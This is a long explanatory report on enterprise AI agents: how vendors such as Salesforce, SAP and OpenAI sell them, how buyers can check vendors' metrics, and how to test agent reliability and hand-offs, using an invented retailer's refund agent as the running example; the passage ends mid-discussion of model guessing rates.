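# Enterprise AI agents: how vendors sell them, how buyers keep them reliable and supervised, and who controls them

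## What a business AI agent is and who sells it

A business AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions in a company's other systems to reach a goal, such as settling a refund claim or closing a customer's account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. It also cites a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but it cautions that such figures are prone to hype.

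A company that buys an agent usually gets the model from one supplier and the software around it from another, and a third may hold the data the agent needs. These suppliers compete, sometimes while also buying from each other, and their competition affects practical matters for the buyer, such as which records the agent can read and who can switch it off.

### Chatbots, drafting assistants, fixed workflows and agents

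In a business AI agent, a model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a pair of boots has split and asks for a refund. A chatbot replies with the returns policy and changes nothing in any other system. An assistant that only drafts, which vendors often call a "copilot", writes a reply and suggests an amount, and an employee reads the draft, sends it and makes the payment. A fixed workflow can make the payment itself, but it follows steps that somebody wrote in advance: look up the order number, compare the date with the 30-day limit, pay or refuse. If the customer left out the order number, the workflow stops, whereas an agent might search by the customer's email address instead.

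Fixed workflows and agents are easy to confuse because both can contain an AI model. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a workflow as a system in which code written beforehand directs the model and its tools, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. For example, a system that uses a model to sort emails into "refund request" or "technical support" is a workflow if code fixes everything that follows.

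Staufer and colleagues used a more exact test to decide which products to include. An agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things in other systems and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, they looked for write access, a free choice of tools and at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step guidance.

Even products that pass this test combine fixed steps with steps that a model controls. Thirteen of the 30 were enterprise products, which Staufer and colleagues describe as typically workflow builders with agent steps. An employee draws a flow chart on the screen, and some of the boxes hand control to a model. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, starts with an agent instead. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce's next era* (2025) explains that its Agent Script feature lets a company insert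 fixed steps and compulsory checkpoints into an agent whose behaviour would otherwise vary from run to run.

There are good reasons to combine fixed workflows with agents. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, because workflows are more predictable for well-defined tasks, while agents cost more and can compound their own errors. Techzine, a trade publication, gives the example of a disputed card charge, where several financial systems have to act in the same order every time. Thomas Saueressig, chief customer officer of the business-software company SAP, told Techzine that companies shouldn't use an agent at all for clear, rule-based processes, even though SAP sells agents. Buyers can usefully ask any vendor which steps the model chooses and which are fixed.

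### The parts of an agent

A model on its own only produces text. When it "uses a tool", it writes a structured request, for instance to look up an order, and other software carries out the request and returns the result. That software is usually an agent platform, which a company uses to build, run and connect its agents. Because the platform and the systems behind it carry out the actions, the company can set limits there that hold regardless of what the model writes.

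| Part | What it is in a refund case | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the request and chooses each next step | A model developer, directly or through the seller of the agent |
| Instructions | The refund policy in ordinary language, and the cases to leave to staff | The buyer, often starting from the seller's template |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as "find order" or "pay refund" | The makers of the order, payment and accounting software, or the agent platform |
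| Company data | Orders, customer records, earlier complaints | The buyer, though the data usually sit in an application vendor's software |
| Permissions | Which records the agent may read, and how much it may pay out | The buyer, using settings in the platform and the connected systems |
| Action log | A record of each call the agent made and what came back | The agent platform |

The models come from very few companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and that only the leading AI developers and some Chinese firms used their own models. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose among models from several developers. Others made the choice for the customer. Breeze, the agent product of the marketing-software company HubSpot, selected a model automatically and supported only OpenAI's models.

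The buyer does most of the work of writing instructions and setting permissions, whichever vendor it chooses. In Salesforce's Agentforce, as described at launch, the customer defines topics, writes plain-language instructions for each and assembles a library of actions for the agent to choose from (Salesforce, 2024). With Presence, OpenAI's customer-service product, the buyer similarly sets limits on the agent's actions, chooses which ones need sign-off and decides which cases go to staff (OpenAI, 2026). Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product of the platform and the business that deploys it. They note that the platform's maker can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model. If a refund goes wrong, it's possible that no single company can see the full cause.

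### One refund request from start to finish

From here on, this report uses an invented retailer, with illustrative figures, as its example. The retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, about 330 a day, and uses an agent to read each one, check the order, apply the refund policy, pay or refuse, and update the accounts. Its policy is to refund faulty goods in full within 30 days of delivery, and to leave any refund above $200 to staff.

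A customer emails to report that a pair of boots has split at the seam. The email includes a photograph but no order number.

1. The arrival of the email starts the agent. No employee has to ask it for anything. (Salesforce made a selling point of this when it launched Agentforce, whose agents can start on a change in data or a signal from another system.)
2. The model reads the email alongside its instructions, classes it as a claim for faulty goods and, lacking an order number, requests a search of the order system by email address.
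3. The search returns two orders. Only one includes boots, at a price of $80, delivered 16 days ago.
4. The model compares the facts with the policy. The goods are faulty, the photograph supports the claim and the 30 days have not run out, so the customer should get the full $80.
5. The model requests a payment of $80 to the original card. Before any money moves, the payment software checks the sum against the agent's permissions. It would block $240, whatever the model had concluded.
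6. The payment software returns a confirmation. The agent then enters the refund in the accounts and marks the order as refunded.
7. The agent writes to the customer and closes the case. The action log now holds every call from the search onwards, with its result.

Anthropic describes agents as typically just models using tools in a loop. The retailer's agent follows this pattern when it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. The guide stresses that an agent should get "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step, which is why the retailer's agent waits for the payment confirmation before it updates the accounts. Builders also commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, so that an agent that can't find an order doesn't keep searching indefinitely.

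The agent's steps depend on the case. If the search had returned no order, the agent might have asked the customer for a receipt. If the boots had cost $240, it would have passed the case to a member of staff (a hand-off), ideally with the order and the correspondence attached. An early mistake can also affect later steps. If the model had picked the wrong order at step 3, the remaining steps could all have run smoothly and refunded the wrong thing. The email is also a risk, because an outsider can put text in it that the agent follows as instructions (prompt injection).

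### How the agent reaches the other systems

The retailer's order software and accounting software are systems of record, which hold the authoritative data on orders and money. If the agent's closing note to the customer mentions a refund but the accounts show none, the retailer treats the accounts as correct and has to resolve the mismatch. An agent can be useful only if it can read from and write to such systems, and there are several ways to connect it.

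The oldest is an API, an interface through which one program reads data from another or tells it to do something. At step 5, the agent platform sends the payment provider's API a message with the order, the amount and the card reference, in the format the provider requires. APIs are dependable, but each one is different, so a developer has to write and maintain a separate connection for every system.

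MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic introduced to reduce this work. The order system provides a list of tools in a common format, describing what each tool does and what information it needs. The agent reads the list and calls "find order", so nobody has to write a connection for that particular pair of products. The tool often still calls the same API. A tool can also start a complete fixed workflow. Salesforce and ServiceNow, another business-software company, opened their platforms to outside agents this way in 2026, according to Techzine. In the retailer's case, the model would decide that a refund is due and call a single "refund" tool. This would start a workflow that pays the refund, updates the order and corrects the accounts in the same sequence every time.

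With the A2A (Agent2Agent) standard, one agent passes a request to another. If the retailer's accounting vendor has its own agent, the refund agent could send it a request to record an $80 refund for faulty goods, and the vendor's agent would work out the entries. The refund agent then doesn't have to handle bookkeeping, but running two models instead of one adds cost and delay, and the second model's choices also need checking. Techzine makes this complaint about SAP, which steers outside agents through its own agent software, Joule. MCP is much more widespread than A2A. Staufer and colleagues found support for MCP in 20 of the 30 agents they studied and for A2A in six, all enterprise products.

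### Who sells agents

Four kinds of company could sell the retailer its refund agent, and each starts from something the others would find hard to get.

Application vendors already hold their customers' data and run their processes. When Salesforce launched Agentforce, it told customers that they could turn their existing automations into actions for an agent, with no separate integration project. Salesforce still uses the Agentforce name. *Salesforce announces AIforce, unlocking the power of its platform using composable agents* (Dotson, 2026) reported the release of Agentforce Coworker in September 2026. SAP sells its agents under the Joule name, and at its 2026 conference it presented more than 50 Joule assistants that manage over 200 specialised agents.

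Microsoft and Google already sell cloud computing and office software. Their advantage is that employees spend the day in their email and documents, so an agent can appear where people work, under a login the company already manages. Staufer and colleagues' index included both Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise at the end of 2025. Product names in this group change quickly. Claw Times' *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, Replacing Custom GPTs with Team-Level Automation*, from a small news site, mentions two 2026 announcements, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and Microsoft's Agent 365. Agent 365 is a control console, software that lists a company's agents, sets their permissions, records their actions and can stop them.

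Until recently, most businesses used model developers' models inside other companies' products. OpenAI now sells its own product, Presence, for customer service and internal work. The sample case in its announcement, a billing problem, runs much like the retailer's refund. The agent understands the request, verifies the customer, looks up the account, applies the policy and takes an approved action. In July 2026, OpenAI offered Presence only to eligible large customers, with its own engineers or selected consultancies leading each installation. Kobsik (2026), in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses*, distinguishes it from OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which companies mostly use internally. A model developer doesn't have the retailer's order history and has to reach it through another company's software.

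Specialist vendors each concentrate on one job. Sierra and Decagon make customer-service agents, and Harvey makes software for lawyers. They depend on other firms for models and data access, and they tell buyers they know the job better. In February, OpenAI (2026) named all three as partners for Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents. Five months later it launched Presence, which competes directly with two of them.

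Salesforce and Anthropic are linked even more closely. Under a partnership called Claudeforce, which Salesforce (2026) announced in August, a salesperson can work inside Claude while every action passes through Salesforce, so the company's business rules still apply. Claude is also the default model in Agentforce Coworker. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, explained the deal this way: "Probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company, and deterministic systems don't reason." That is a fair account of why the two firms need each other, but it is still unclear which of them the customer will come to regard as the main supplier.

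### From Agentforce to the model developers' own products

Salesforce (2024) unveiled Agentforce on 12 September 2024 and put it on general sale on 29 October, presenting it as a step beyond chatbots and copilots. A year later it released Agentforce 360. SiliconANGLE took the product's fixed steps and monitoring tools as a sign that the company was moving from hype to harder engineering. OpenAI launched Frontier on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, described agents that could operate Salesforce and the personnel software Workday, and asked whether the platform might eventually replace them. In April Salesforce responded to the wider shift with Headless 360, which lets outside agents use its data and workflows without opening its screens. OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Work, an agent that acts across a user's apps and files, on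 9 July. Shrivastav (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Work, GPT-5.6 To Expand Enterprise AI Push*, saw it as a challenge to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Presence followed on 22 July and Claudeforce on 26 August. In September Salesforce presented AIforce, a layer that brings its data and workflows into other companies' AI tools. Millward (2026), in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*, reported that the company was trying to dispel the fear that such tools would make its own software obsolete. Salesforce's Marc Benioff and other vendors answer that AI tools are useless without the data on their platforms.

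## Checking what vendors claim

Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it would buy Fin, whose agent answers customers by chat, email and phone, for about $3.6 billion. It said Fin's own AI model had "industry-leading resolution rates", higher than those of the leading general-purpose models. That may well be true, but a retailer deciding whether to let the agent handle refunds can't do much with the claim without knowing what counts as a resolution, which kinds of case were included, and who did the counting.

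### Turning a claim into a question

Suppose a vendor tells the retailer that its agent resolves 80% of refund requests (all figures in this example are illustrative). The retailer should first check what the vendor counts as a refund request. Answering "when will my refund arrive?" is much easier than judging whether a split seam is a fault, and the vendor could count both.

The vendor's 80% may cover only simpler cases, if those are all its existing customers send the agent. For the retailer, such cases might make up 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests, so the agent would resolve 4,800, or 48% of the total. Some vendors may also count a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, which would include people who gave up and phoned instead. If 480 of the 4,800 did that, the agent really settled 4,320 cases, or 43% of all requests.

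The number of test cases matters as well. An agent that succeeds in 40 of 50 cases has an 80% success rate in the test, but its long-run rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 90%. With 800 successes in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 77% to 82%. Both ranges assume that the test cases resemble the ones the retailer will send.

It also matters who measured the result. A vendor that counts successes from its agent's own logs will include a refund on the wrong order, because every step ran without an error. Only someone who checks the accounts would notice the mistake. The retailer should also ask whether the product is on general release or in preview. During a preview, the vendor is still testing the product with some customers and may change or withdraw it.

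A checkable version of the claim would give, for example, the share of all refund requests a named customer received last month that the agent paid or refused correctly. The figure would come from the version now on sale, and a case would count only if no employee touched it and the shopper did not get in touch again within 14 days. A vendor may not have that number, which is useful to know before signing.

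Salesforce's claim about Fin doesn't get far on this test. The announcement supports it with a link to a press article about Fin's model beating GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a comparison between models. The retailer would be buying a model together with its tools, instructions and connections, and any of those could be the weak part. (Benchmarks, the standard tests behind many such comparisons, have problems of their own, which the next section covers.)

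### Salesforce's count of tasks

Vendors also publish totals across all their customers. The most prominent is Salesforce's count of "Agentic Work Units". On 2 December 2026 the company cited 7.2 billion for the quarter to October, compared with a restated 4 billion.

Salesforce introduced the unit in February. Its results release for the quarter to January, *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF*, describes the unit as a measure of "tasks accomplished by an AI Agent". It puts the total to date at 2.4 billion across Agentforce and Slack, the company's workplace messaging app.

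That description doesn't define how large a task is. When the retailer's agent refunds the $80 boots, it searches for the order, requests the payment, enters the refund in the accounts and writes to the customer. This could count as one task or four, so 10,000 refund requests could produce 10,000 units or 40,000. A badly designed agent that searches three times for the same order might produce more units than a good one. The description also doesn't require anyone to check whether the task was done correctly.

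Press accounts of the December comparison differ in how precisely they date the 4 billion figure. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) attached it only to "an earlier period", whereas Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026) identified the previous quarter, which ended in July. Salesforce's own earlier figures support Faisal's date. In May Salesforce (2026) reported a total of 3.8 billion units, so no single quarter up to April could have come near 4 billion without an enormous revision. In August Salesforce (2026) reported 3.2 billion for the quarter to July and 7.0 billion to date.

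The restatement therefore added about 800 million tasks, or 25%, to a quarter that had already ended. Faisal calls the new figure "recalibrated" and gives no reason for the change. My best guess is that the new figure uses a wider definition, since EconoTimes describes the December count as covering AI "agents and features", while the February description mentioned only agents.

The restatement makes Salesforce's growth look slower. The rise from 4 billion to 7.2 billion is 80%, whereas the rise from the original 3.2 billion would have been 125%. If the company did widen the definition, restating the older quarter was the honest way to compare the two. The retailer still can't tell how many of the 7.2 billion tasks resemble a refund and how many are simpler jobs, such as short summaries of Slack messages. It's also unclear whether the total includes Fin, which Salesforce finished buying during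 that quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

Salesforce's figures already had a smaller inconsistency before December. The totals to date rose by 1.4 billion, from 2.4 billion in January to 3.8 billion in April. But in August Salesforce put the July quarter's growth at 97%, which implies about 1.6 billion for the April quarter, and rounding explains only part of the gap.

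### Revenue, deals and paid use

Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of tasks, because a customer has to agree to pay. For four quarters, Salesforce separately published Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, which is roughly the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at the time. The first figure was $540 million, for the quarter to October 2025. Alpha Spread, an investment-data site, records it with the transcript of that quarter's results call.

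| Quarter ending | Agentic Work Units | Agentforce annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unit not yet introduced | $540 million |
| January 2026 | 2.4 billion to date | $800 million |
| April 2026 | 3.8 billion to date, so roughly 1.4 to 1.6 billion in the quarter | Over $1 billion |
| July 2026 | 3.2 billion in the quarter, later restated as 4 billion | Over $1.5 billion, on a wider definition |
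| October 2026 | 7.2 billion in the quarter | No separate figure, according to Faisal |

Faisal credits the news site Semafor with noticing the omission and dates the $1 billion mark to August 2026, but Salesforce had already reported passing it in May. The July figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because Salesforce began including its other AI offerings, Slackbot (an assistant inside Slack) and Headless 360, in the Agentforce total that quarter. Even so, $1.5 billion was only about 3% of the company's annual revenue at the time.

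Salesforce also often gives a larger figure that combines Agentforce with Data 360, its product for bringing a company's data together. This figure reached nearly $3.9 billion in July, but much of it has nothing to do with agents. In January, when the combined figure was $2.9 billion, Salesforce attributed $1.1 billion of it to cloud software from Informatica, a data-management company it had bought. A buyer who is quoted "AI and data" revenue should ask how much of it comes from AI.

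Salesforce stopped publishing the separate figure while it was still rising. Faisal reports that the company has given no detailed public reason, and suggests that revenue from agents is hard to isolate because Salesforce increasingly includes them in licences customers already buy. Faisal also relays Semafor's observation that companies tend to drop a measure once it no longer helps them. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows that revenue fell. The change also fits a reorganisation earlier in the year, when Salesforce (2026) regrouped its reported revenue under two headings, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other". The first covers ordinary sales and service software with agents built into it, so it doesn't measure what customers pay for agents. *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company then removed "Agentforce" from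 the names of its top products in September. Anyone comparing figures across 2026 has to check what the name covered at the time.

Customer numbers have similar problems. In September 2025, Salesforce (2025) reported over 12,500 deals since the launch of Agentforce, only about half of them paid. By December, paid deals had reached 9,500, according to Salesforce (2025). The February release gave a total of 29,000 deals but didn't say in its highlights how many were paid. One company can sign several deals, and signing one doesn't mean it has put an agent to work. More than 60% of bookings for Agentforce and Data 360 in the quarter covered by the February release came from existing customers buying more. That is encouraging, because companies rarely buy more of a product they have found useless, although a bundle or a discount might also persuade them.

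The most useful measure for the retailer would be the number of paying customers whose agents handle real cases. Salesforce reported a related figure in February, when it said "accounts in production" had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter, but it gave no starting number in that list of highlights. Growth of 50% could be from 200 accounts to 300 or from 10,000 to 15,000.

Use of Agentforce is growing much faster than revenue from it. Between April and July, the quarterly task count roughly doubled, while revenue grew by about a quarter, measured from the $1.2 billion that Futurum Group's *Salesforce Q1 FY 2027* gives for April. Some of that revenue growth came from the wider definition. Futurum Group, a technology analyst firm, had already observed in the April results that product activity seemed to be growing faster than contracted subscriptions. Customers may be getting more for their money,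 or much of the activity may be free, trivial, or included in licences they would have bought anyway. Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% after the December results, but Wheatley attributes that to a weak forecast for the company as a whole, so the fall is weak evidence of whether the agents work.

### SAP's 224 agents

In May 2026, SAP announced 224 agents and 51 assistants, at mixed stages of release. Such counts depend on how the vendor divides up the work. One refund agent could become four if SAP listed order lookup, policy checking, payment and bookkeeping separately. The retailer needs one or two of the 224 agents, and it should ask for the release status of those by name, with a written date for any not yet on general release. SAP's access rules separately determine whether outside agents may reach the same SAP data.

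There is little evidence of use. In a survey by an SAP user group, 3% of respondents were using Joule in production. SAP replied that fewer than 100 organisations had answered. That is a fair objection, since 3% would then be at most three organisations, and even a random sample that small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The sample wasn't random either, and it's hard to know whether the result is too high or too low. Members of a user group may be keener than average, or may have answered because they were annoyed.

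Even 9% would still be low for a product that SAP puts at the centre of its strategy. The survey's small sample makes it weak evidence of low use, but that doesn't suggest that use is high. SAP is far better placed than a user group to count the customers running Joule on real work. If the survey is badly wrong, SAP could settle the matter by publishing that count and clearly defining what it includes.

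### Agent washing

"Agent washing" means selling chatbots, assistants and scripted automation as agents without adding much ability to act. The research firm Gartner used the term in a June 2025 press release, *Gartner Predicts Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Canceled by End of 2027*, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real".

The estimate is widely repeated, but the press release didn't include a list of the 130, a count of the thousands or a test that a product had to pass. Any such test would also have had to account for the many products that are part workflow and part agent. It's probably best to treat 130 as an opinion, now well over a year old, from analysts who see a lot of vendors.

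The retailer can run its own test in an afternoon. It gives the product the email about the boots, with no order number, and watches the action log. An agent should look for the order some other way. The retailer then tries an email that could refer to either of two orders, and one from a customer who changes her mind halfway through. A workflow relabelled as an agent will stop or follow the same path every time.

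A product that fails the check may still be worth buying, since a fixed workflow may be all the retailer needs. The failure does harm when a buyer pays extra for flexibility the product lacks, or plans to move staff because it assumes the software will handle untidy cases.

US regulators have acted against some false claims about business AI. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, issued an order against Presto Automation. Presto sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders still needed human help. A buyer can uncover this kind of gap by asking how much of the work happens without staff.

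The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law on deceptive advertising, has pursued sellers directly. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said testing showed 53% accuracy on general text. That August it sued Air AI, which had marketed its conversational AI to small businesses as a replacement for human sales and service staff. The FTC alleged that some customers had lost as much as $250,000. Much of the complaint concerned promised earnings and refunds rather than what the software could do.

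These cases establish that a seller needs evidence for a specific performance claim. They are less useful against vaguer phrases like "industry-leading" and "transforming into an agentic enterprise", which are hard to disprove. That is another reason for the retailer to get a number into the contract.

### Surveys of adoption and returns

Surveys can correct for vendors' enthusiasm if the reader checks what respondents were asked. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That included 39% that were only experimenting and 23% that were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business. No more than 10% were scaling up agents in any one department, such as customer service. Someone could accurately quote either the 62% or the 10%, depending on the case they wanted to make. Respondents were describing their own organisations,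 and McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, didn't audit the answers.

In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents said AI had some effect on their organisation's operating profit, and most of them put the effect below 5%. The question covered all kinds of AI, so these figures don't measure the effect of agents alone.

A more careful survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, February 2026), covered almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, using samples chosen to represent firms of different sizes and industries. About 70% of firms were using AI. Over 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years, but the executives expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three.

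The sampling makes this better evidence than a poll of a consultancy's contacts, but it too is about AI in general, and most of the three years came before agents were widely on sale. Executives might also miss an effect confined to one team. If the retailer's agent halved the time its staff spend on refunds, a chief executive asked about the whole company might not notice. So the survey is good evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the typical firm, but it is little help in judging whether a refund agent would pay for itself.

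For Agentforce, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* covered a report on Salesforce's customers in August 2026. Customers doubted whether their data was in good enough order and whether they were ready to run agents. These doubts are consistent with the gap between signed deals and agents in production. If the retailer's order records are full of duplicates, its agent will pick the wrong pair of boots no matter which vendor supplied the agent.

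TechRadar also raised the possibility of cancelled projects. The usual reference on this is still Gartner's 2025 forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. The release also cited a poll of 3,412 people at a Gartner webinar in January 2025, but the poll measured investment rather than cancellations. In it, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly and 42% cautiously. The 40% figure is an analysts' forecast that nobody can check until 2028. A high cancellation rate wouldn't by itself show that agents had failed, because cancelling a cheap pilot after two months may be a sensible decision.

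### The 95% failure rate

A much bleaker figure, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, spread worldwide in the summer of 2025. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People still quote the report, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the research ended in June 2025 and the products have changed a great deal since.

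The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses collected at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% includes the 40% that had never looked into such a tool. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, 25% succeeded.

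The definition of success was also demanding and somewhat loose. It required a marked effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had remarked on, so a tool that saved some money without anyone commenting on it could fail to qualify. General-purpose chatbots did far better on the same chart, at about 40% of organisations. Challapally and colleagues described the figures as directionally accurate and based on interviews rather than official company data. The report recommended more adaptive, agent-like systems as the remedy while NANDA was developing technology for networks of agents. That doesn't invalidate the interviews, but a buyer would want to know about such an interest if a vendor had published the report.

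What survives is the more modest finding that most pilots of specialised tools in early 2025 didn't lead to lasting use.

### Customer success stories

Vendors' customer stories deserve more credit than they get. A named company has put its reputation behind the product, its staff can answer questions, and the figures are sometimes more specific than anything in a survey. But vendors choose which customers to feature, and they leave out those whose projects stalled. When Salesforce published its February results, it invited the chief executives of SharkNinja, Wyndham Hotels & Resorts and SaaStr to join a broadcast for investors. Three good cases show that success is possible, but the retailer can't learn from them how often it happens.

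In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced first-month results for a customer-service assistant it had built with OpenAI. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and had handled tasks including refunds and returns. It also reported that customers finished in under 2 minutes on average, compared with 11 before, that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and that satisfaction matched that of human staff. Klarna estimated that the assistant would increase its profit by $40 million that year.

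Klarna's claim is strong when judged by the retailer's questions. It specifies the work, the share of chats, the number of cases and the product's status, and the fall in repeat enquiries suggests that customers weren't simply giving up. Its main weaknesses are that Klarna measured the results itself, the figures covered a single month, and the profit was a projection. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that concentrating on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again while keeping the assistant. A retailer that phones a reference customer should therefore ask for results from the sixth or twelfth month as well as the first, and ask which cases have gone back to staff.

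## Testing whether an agent is reliable enough

Klarna got its results with its own customers and policies. The retailer's are different, so it needs results on its own cases before its agent pays anyone. The success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task correctly, is the obvious figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same case, how much harm its failures do, or whether it hands over the cases it can't handle.

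Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a similar division from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when a customer words a request differently or a tool fails), predictability and the severity of errors separately from the success rate. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unattended. The retailer is buying the agent so that no employee has to read every draft, which means nobody would be checking for wrong refunds.

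### What a 90% success rate can hide

Suppose a refund takes eight steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. (The retailer's figures in this section are all illustrative.) If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the agent completes the whole refund correctly about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Roughly 1,500 of the 10,000 monthly requests would then contain a mistake. A vendor that measures accuracy per step could still truthfully quote 98%. The whole-task figure could be higher than 85%, because mistakes may cluster in the same few refunds or the agent may correct an early mistake.

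The same multiplication applies to repeated attempts at one case. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every case, its chance of getting a given case right eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Real agents with the same average usually do better, because some cases are easy and others hard. All three mixes of cases below have an average success rate of 90%.

| Mix of cases | Chance of eight successes in a row |
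|---|---|
| Every case equally hard, 90% success on each | 43% |
| 80% easy cases (99% success), 20% hard ones (54% success) | 74% |
| 90% of cases always succeed, 10% always fail | 90% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on average will succeed eight times in a row on the same task at least 43% of the time, and any spread in difficulty between tasks raises that figure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early test of customer-service agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks. It succeeded eight times in a row about 25% of the time, compared with the 2% or so expected if the tasks had been equally hard.

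Testing each request eight times is useful, even though a shopper sends it only once, because the three mixes in the table call for different responses. If the failures all come from recognisable cases, such as orders split over two parcels, the retailer can send those cases to staff and keep the agent for the rest. If the agent fails one time in ten on requests about ordinary boots, no rule can identify the failures in advance, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. A case that passed once in testing could also fail on the first day of live use.

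Yao and colleagues call their measure of consistency "pass^k". The tester runs each case n times and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If six of eight runs succeed, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that case is 54%. The tester then averages the results over all the cases.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, and for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every case, it is practically 100% by the eighth attempt. It suits writing code, where a program can try several versions and keep one that works. It doesn't suit the retailer's refunds, because the retailer can't pay a refund several times and keep the best attempt. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score is different again, because an agent that fails a case every time gets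 full marks. A buyer who sees "consistency" on a vendor's slide should ask which measure it refers to.

### Serious errors and hand-offs

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Fifty clumsy letters would do the retailer less damage than one refund paid to a stranger's card. Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an average would bury the rare disaster. The retailer should do the same and write down before testing what counts as a serious error: paying the wrong person, say, or paying twice, or sending one customer's address to another. (The next section puts a price on errors.)

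Rabanser and colleagues looked for rule-breaking in simulated customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model they tested. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare, but the result is still worrying for anyone buying an agent to handle refunds.

An agent can avoid some errors by handing off the cases it is likely to get wrong, but it needs some signal of doubt to identify them. Researchers often ask the model to rate its confidence in each case, then check the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Ratings are well calibrated if they match the success rate, so 80% of the cases rated at 80% should succeed. They discriminate well if successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that rates every case at 90% and succeeds in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings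 don't help the retailer decide which cases to send to staff.

Discrimination greatly affects how many errors the agent makes on the cases it keeps. Suppose the agent would get 1,000 of the 10,000 requests wrong and hands off the 1,500 it is least confident about. With good discrimination, those 1,500 might include 800 of the errors, leaving 200 among the 8,500 it handles alone, or about 2%. If the ratings were no better than chance, the hand-offs would include only 150 errors, and the agent would still get 10% of its own cases wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and that discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not in a test of general research tasks.

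### Capability and caution

A model that answers when it doesn't know is poorly suited to deciding when to hand off a task. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with a set of factual questions. The original set, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, but the firm has since removed those that had become too easy. The test takes the questions a model didn't get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", though it is easier to think of it as a guessing rate.

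More capable models aren't necessarily more cautious about guessing. In autumn 2026, leading models' guessing rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra ranked second for overall capability in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a guessing rate of only 8%.

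A model that knows more has fewer chances to guess, though, so a guessing rate isn't an error rate. The published scores are enough to estimate roughly what happens over 1,000 questions.

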